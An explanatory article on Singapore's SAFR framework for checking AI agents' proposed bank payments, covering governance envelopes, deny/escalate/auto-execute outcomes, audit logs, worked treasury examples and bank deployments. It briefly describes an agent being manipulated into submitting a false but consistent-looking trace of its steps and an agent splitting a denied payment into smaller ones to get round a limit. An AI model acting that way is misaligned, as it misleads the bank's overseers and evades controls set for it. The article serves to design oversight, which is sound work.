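Under SAFR, an agent submits a "governance envelope" with each proposed action. This structured record covers what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. It also includes a trace of the steps so far, such as the data the agent retrieved and the checks it made. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that handle the envelope.

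The system matches the proposal to a registered agent before it evaluates anything else. This works only if each agent has its own credentials. If two agents and a developer share one login, the bank can't tell which of them proposed a payment.

The system then retrieves the controls that apply from the bank's policies, regulation, product rules and the customer's mandate. Boksic explains that SAFR separates generic controls, such as exposure limits, from controls specific to AI, such as checks on whether the evidence is good enough. Checking a limit produces the same result every time, but a judgement about evidence may come from a model and can be wrong, so a bank shouldn't let a favourable judgement override a limit.

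A "disposition engine" assesses the action against these controls. It considers whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. It then chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Deny:** the action does not go ahead.
- **Escalate:** a person must review the action first, which is prior review.
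- **Auto-execute:** the agent acts alone.
- **Observe:** the action goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring.

According to Boksic, SAFR criticises current escalation methods, which are often an e-mail or a dashboard flag with no deadline or audit record. Citigroup's monitoring team relied on such an e-mail in 2022, and nobody answered it. An escalation should name the person responsible, set a deadline and state what happens if nobody answers. For most payments, the safest default is not to move the money.

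Finally, an audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. Any change to an entry should be detectable. A common method is to store in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The log should include denied proposals too, since an agent that proposes the same forbidden payment 40 times probably has a fault.

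According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can install the checks by building agents that produce the envelope themselves or by putting a gateway between existing agents and the systems they use. An envelope produced by the agent can explain the agent's reasons, but SAFR acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but consistent-looking trace. A gateway records what the agent actually sent. If the agent reports that it compared an invoice with a purchase order, but the gateway has no record of it opening the order, the bank should stop the payment. Using both methods therefore protects better than using either alone.

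Runtime checks don't help if an agent can reach the payment system by a route that bypasses them. Treblle found that 17% of the connection points it tracked were live but received no legitimate traffic. The figure comes from its own data and isn't specific to banks, but a bank is likely to miss forgotten connections like these when it sets up checkpoints.

### Four proposals from a treasury agent

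Suppose a bank lets an agent pay a manufacturer's invoices. The mandate allows up to $50,000 a payment and $200,000 a day, and only to suppliers on a list. One day the agent makes these proposals:

| Proposal | Result of the checks | Outcome | Approved so far that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 to a listed supplier | Within every limit | Auto-execute | $32,000 |
| $18,000 to a new payee | Payee not on the list | Escalate | $32,000 |
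| $68,000 to a listed supplier | Above the payment limit | Deny | $32,000 |
| 20 payments of $9,000 to listed suppliers | The 19th would bring the total to $203,000 | Auto-execute 18, deny two | $194,000 |

For the $32,000 payment, the system confirms the agent's identity, finds the supplier on the list and compares the amount with both limits. The invoice matches an order, so the payment goes through faster than a person could open the file.

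The $18,000 invoice comes from an existing supplier that has apparently changed its bank account. Fraudsters often send invoices like this, so the reviewer should phone the supplier on a number the company already has, not the one on the invoice. If she approves the payment at 4 p.m., the system has to check it again using the current total instead of the morning's, because the agent has spent $194,000 by then and another $18,000 would exceed the daily limit.

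The bank could have escalated the $68,000 payment too. It denied the payment instead because an employee with the authority to pay such an invoice can do so herself, without extending the agent's mandate. But the agent might then propose two payments of $34,000, each within the limit. ESMA's warning about traders who split blocked orders applies here, and the bank can prevent such splitting by adding up all payments for the same invoice.

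Each of the 20 small payments looks harmless on its own. The daily limit stops the last two only if the system keeps its running total up to date. If the agent submits all 20 at once and the system updates the total only after money has left the account, every check will use the old total of $32,000 and approve another $9,000. The manufacturer will end up paying out $212,000. The system therefore has to reserve each amount when it approves a payment, and release it if the payment fails.

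A check for unusual behaviour might have reacted much earlier. If the manufacturer normally makes six payments a day, 20 within a minute should trigger an escalation after the first few. But the check needs a record of normal activity, which the bank won't have when it launches the agent.

### What banks in Singapore say their agents do

Singapore's banks mostly describe agents that prepare work for employees. According to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*, UOB has about 300 uses of data, analytics and AI, including 30 live internal agents. The agents help staff with customer checks, money-laundering screening, fraud detection and customer service.

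In May 2026, DBS was testing agents for teams and for the whole bank in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere, its chief executive told The Business Times (*新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施*). Its legal and compliance departments use a mix of models and agents to detect fraud, draft reports of suspicious transactions and negotiate standard terms with suppliers. DBS says its AI projects created S$1 billion of value in 2025, but that figure is self-reported and covers AI in general, so it is poor evidence of what agents contribute.

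OCBC is deploying a platform of agents to run checks on wealthy customers (Cheesley, 2026, *OCBC Uses AI To Ease Wealthy Clients' Onboarding Pain*). A manager at Fenergo, a compliance software company, told The Business Times that many banks are still running pilots in controlled environments (*How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*).

SAFR includes case studies from OCBC and its private bank, Bank of Singapore, as well as Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle and Manulife. They include payment agents that work within mandates and wealth-management agents that review documents and write structured assessments. Bank of Singapore has separately described a wealth-management agent of this kind.

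That agent drafts source-of-wealth reports, which explain how wealthy clients got their money and help the bank detect money laundering. The project began as a trial in August 2024 with an MAS grant, according to Bank of Singapore's *Accelerating compliance transformation with Generative AI* (2025). OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* explains that the agent starts and coordinates the necessary tasks itself. Relationship managers review and correct the draft before submitting it to internal review teams, according to The Straits Times (2025).

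The Asset's *Bank of Singapore generates SoW reports with agentic AI* (2025) reports that writing time fell from ten days to one hour. This is a large saving, but it doesn't show how many drafts contain false statements or how many of those the managers notice. Managers used to learn what was in the documents by spending days assembling them. A manager who reads only a finished draft may not notice that a family company was sold five years after the client claims to have spent the proceeds. The bank could test this by planting such errors in a sample of drafts.

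OCBC centrally monitors all its generative and agentic models for accuracy, consistency and invented facts. It also says that agentic systems in general improve continuously through memory and learning. If the source-of-wealth agent does this, good test results from March may not apply to the drafts it writes in June, so the bank should repeat the tests after the agent has built up new memories.

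### Agents that work for customers

A bank can register its own agents and set their limits, but it has much less control over an agent that a customer brings. Meta's Muse, which can make reservations and purchases for its user, reached Singapore's app store on 28 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money*, JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to accounts, and DBS, OCBC and UOB have raised concerns.

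At the Singapore Fintech Festival on 19 November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents their login details (The Straits Times, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). He said the bank can't tell whether an agent using a customer's login has her full authority or is acting within her instructions. The login also lets the agent do anything the customer can, so if she wants it only to pay her phone bill, she can't stop it from emptying her savings account.

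MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to replace shared logins. Through it, the bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent a separate, secure channel. For example, if a customer authorised payments of up to $5,000 but the bank accepted no more than $1,000 from an agent it had never dealt with, the $1,000 limit would apply.

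MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled environment for trials, with the new Future of Finance Institute. In one trial, agents would monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments, decide when to move money, and make permitted transfers with tokenised deposits (digital tokens that represent money in a bank). The company would set the mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and terms for accepting instructions. In the other, customers' agents would make payments with tokenised deposits or stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value).

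The protocol would address identity and authority better than liability. A bank could prove that an agent had a valid mandate to book a flight, but not that the customer wanted the airport the agent chose. Mastercard and Google have developed a framework called Verifiable Intent that sends the user's original instructions with the payment. This would help settle disputes where the agent ignored a clear instruction, but if the instruction was vague, someone would still have to decide who pays.

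### How long a clean record should be

Once an agent has worked well for some months, a bank will want to raise its limits. There is good reason to do so for routine tasks, because review costs money and reviewers who approve nearly everything stop paying attention. Pan argues in The Business Times that an agent assembling documents within tight permissions may not need human approval, but a large transfer to a new counterparty may need it.

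Suppose the treasury agent has proposed 1,000 payments, a person reviewed each one, and none was wrong. With no errors in *n* payments, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), in this case 0.3%. If an error costs $40,000, the expected loss without review could be as high as $120 a payment. If a review costs $10, the bank would need 12,000 payments without an error before it could be confident that review costs more than the losses it prevents.

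For small payments where an error costs $1,000, only 300 clean payments would be enough. A bank can therefore let an agent make small payments alone long before it stops reviewing large ones. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, review is worth half as much, and 6,000 clean payments would be enough for the large ones.

A record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier replaces the language model, the bank should at least run past cases from the audit log through the new version and compare its proposals with the old ones. A clean record is weak evidence about fraud, because a patient fraudster can send small, genuine invoices for months until the bank raises the limits.

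Mandates could also adjust automatically as circumstances change. Pan raised this idea with an executive of an international bank, who called it a hard question that the bank would have to study further. A bank could reasonably let software tighten a mandate immediately, for instance by cutting the payment limit to $10,000 after an unusual series of proposals. Only someone outside the department that benefits from a higher limit should be able to raise it.

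### Faster than anyone can review

The calculation above assumed that an error costs one payment, but a fast agent can repeat an error until it reaches a limit. If nobody notices until evening, the treasury agent's error could cost the full $200,000, and by the same reasoning the bank would need 60,000 clean payments to justify dropping review.

Escalation doesn't solve this if people are sent more proposals than they can review properly. Suppose a bank's agents make 2,000 proposals a day and the system escalates 5% of them. At ten minutes each, the 100 reviews take almost 17 hours a day. If a new model makes the agents' behaviour look unusual and the rate rises to 20%, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, and the reviewers will either fall behind or start approving proposals without checking them properly.

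But agents often don't have to act so quickly. If an invoice is due on Friday, a payment scheduled for Tuesday can wait 15 minutes. The bank could limit the agent to five payments a minute and hold any payment above $20,000 for 15 minutes, during which a person or another check could cancel it. The delay would barely affect the manufacturer. Banks should require a justification for speed, as they do for higher limits, though some tasks, such as stopping a fraud, do need it.

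A kill function would stop further payments, as in trading, but it wouldn't recover those that had already settled.

### A valid payment under a bad mandate

Runtime checks compare a proposal with the mandate, so if the mandate is wrong, they can approve every mistake. Suppose some of the manufacturer's suppliers offer a discount for payment within ten days, and the treasurer tells the agent to pay all listed suppliers within ten days. She forgot that most of them offer no discount and allow 60 days to pay.

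The agent now pays $150,000 a day about 50 days early, with no benefit to the company. If the company borrows at 5% a year, each day's payments cost it about $1,000 in interest. Every payment is within the limits and goes to a listed supplier for a real invoice. This record looks perfect, so the bank might even raise the agent's limits.

The manufacturer would find the mistake only by looking at results, such as the average time it takes to pay suppliers that offer no discount. It could also test the mandate before launch by running last month's invoices through the agent without sending any money, then asking the treasurer to identify payments she would not have made. This takes a few hours and would probably expose the error on the first page. Chia told the festival audience that consumers and businesses need to keep meaningful control over their agents' objectives, which is hard if they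 see only a list of approved payments.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

A daily total doesn't catch spending that builds up over several days. An agent that spends its full daily limit of $200,000 on each of 20 working days pays out $4 million in a month, so the manufacturer also needs a monthly limit.

Agents can also cause problems in combination. Suppose the manufacturer has $900,000 in its account and must pay $700,000 in wages tomorrow. The payments agent spends $180,000 on invoices, and another agent, which invests spare cash, moves $190,000 into a one-month deposit. Either transaction alone would leave enough for the wages, but together they leave $530,000, which is $170,000 short. Each agent stayed within its mandate and has a clean record. The bank can prevent this by checking every proposal against a minimum balance for the account, whichever agent made it.

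Customers' AI agents that search for better interest rates could move deposits out of low-paying accounts very quickly, and The Business Times warns that this could worsen a bank run. Suppose a bank has 100,000 depositors with an average of $20,000 each, and 5% have told their agents to withdraw everything at the first bad news. Those agents could withdraw $100 million within minutes. They would have genuine identities and valid mandates, so checks on individual transfers would find nothing wrong. The bank could slow the transfers, but customers who discover that they can't withdraw their money are likely to panic more.
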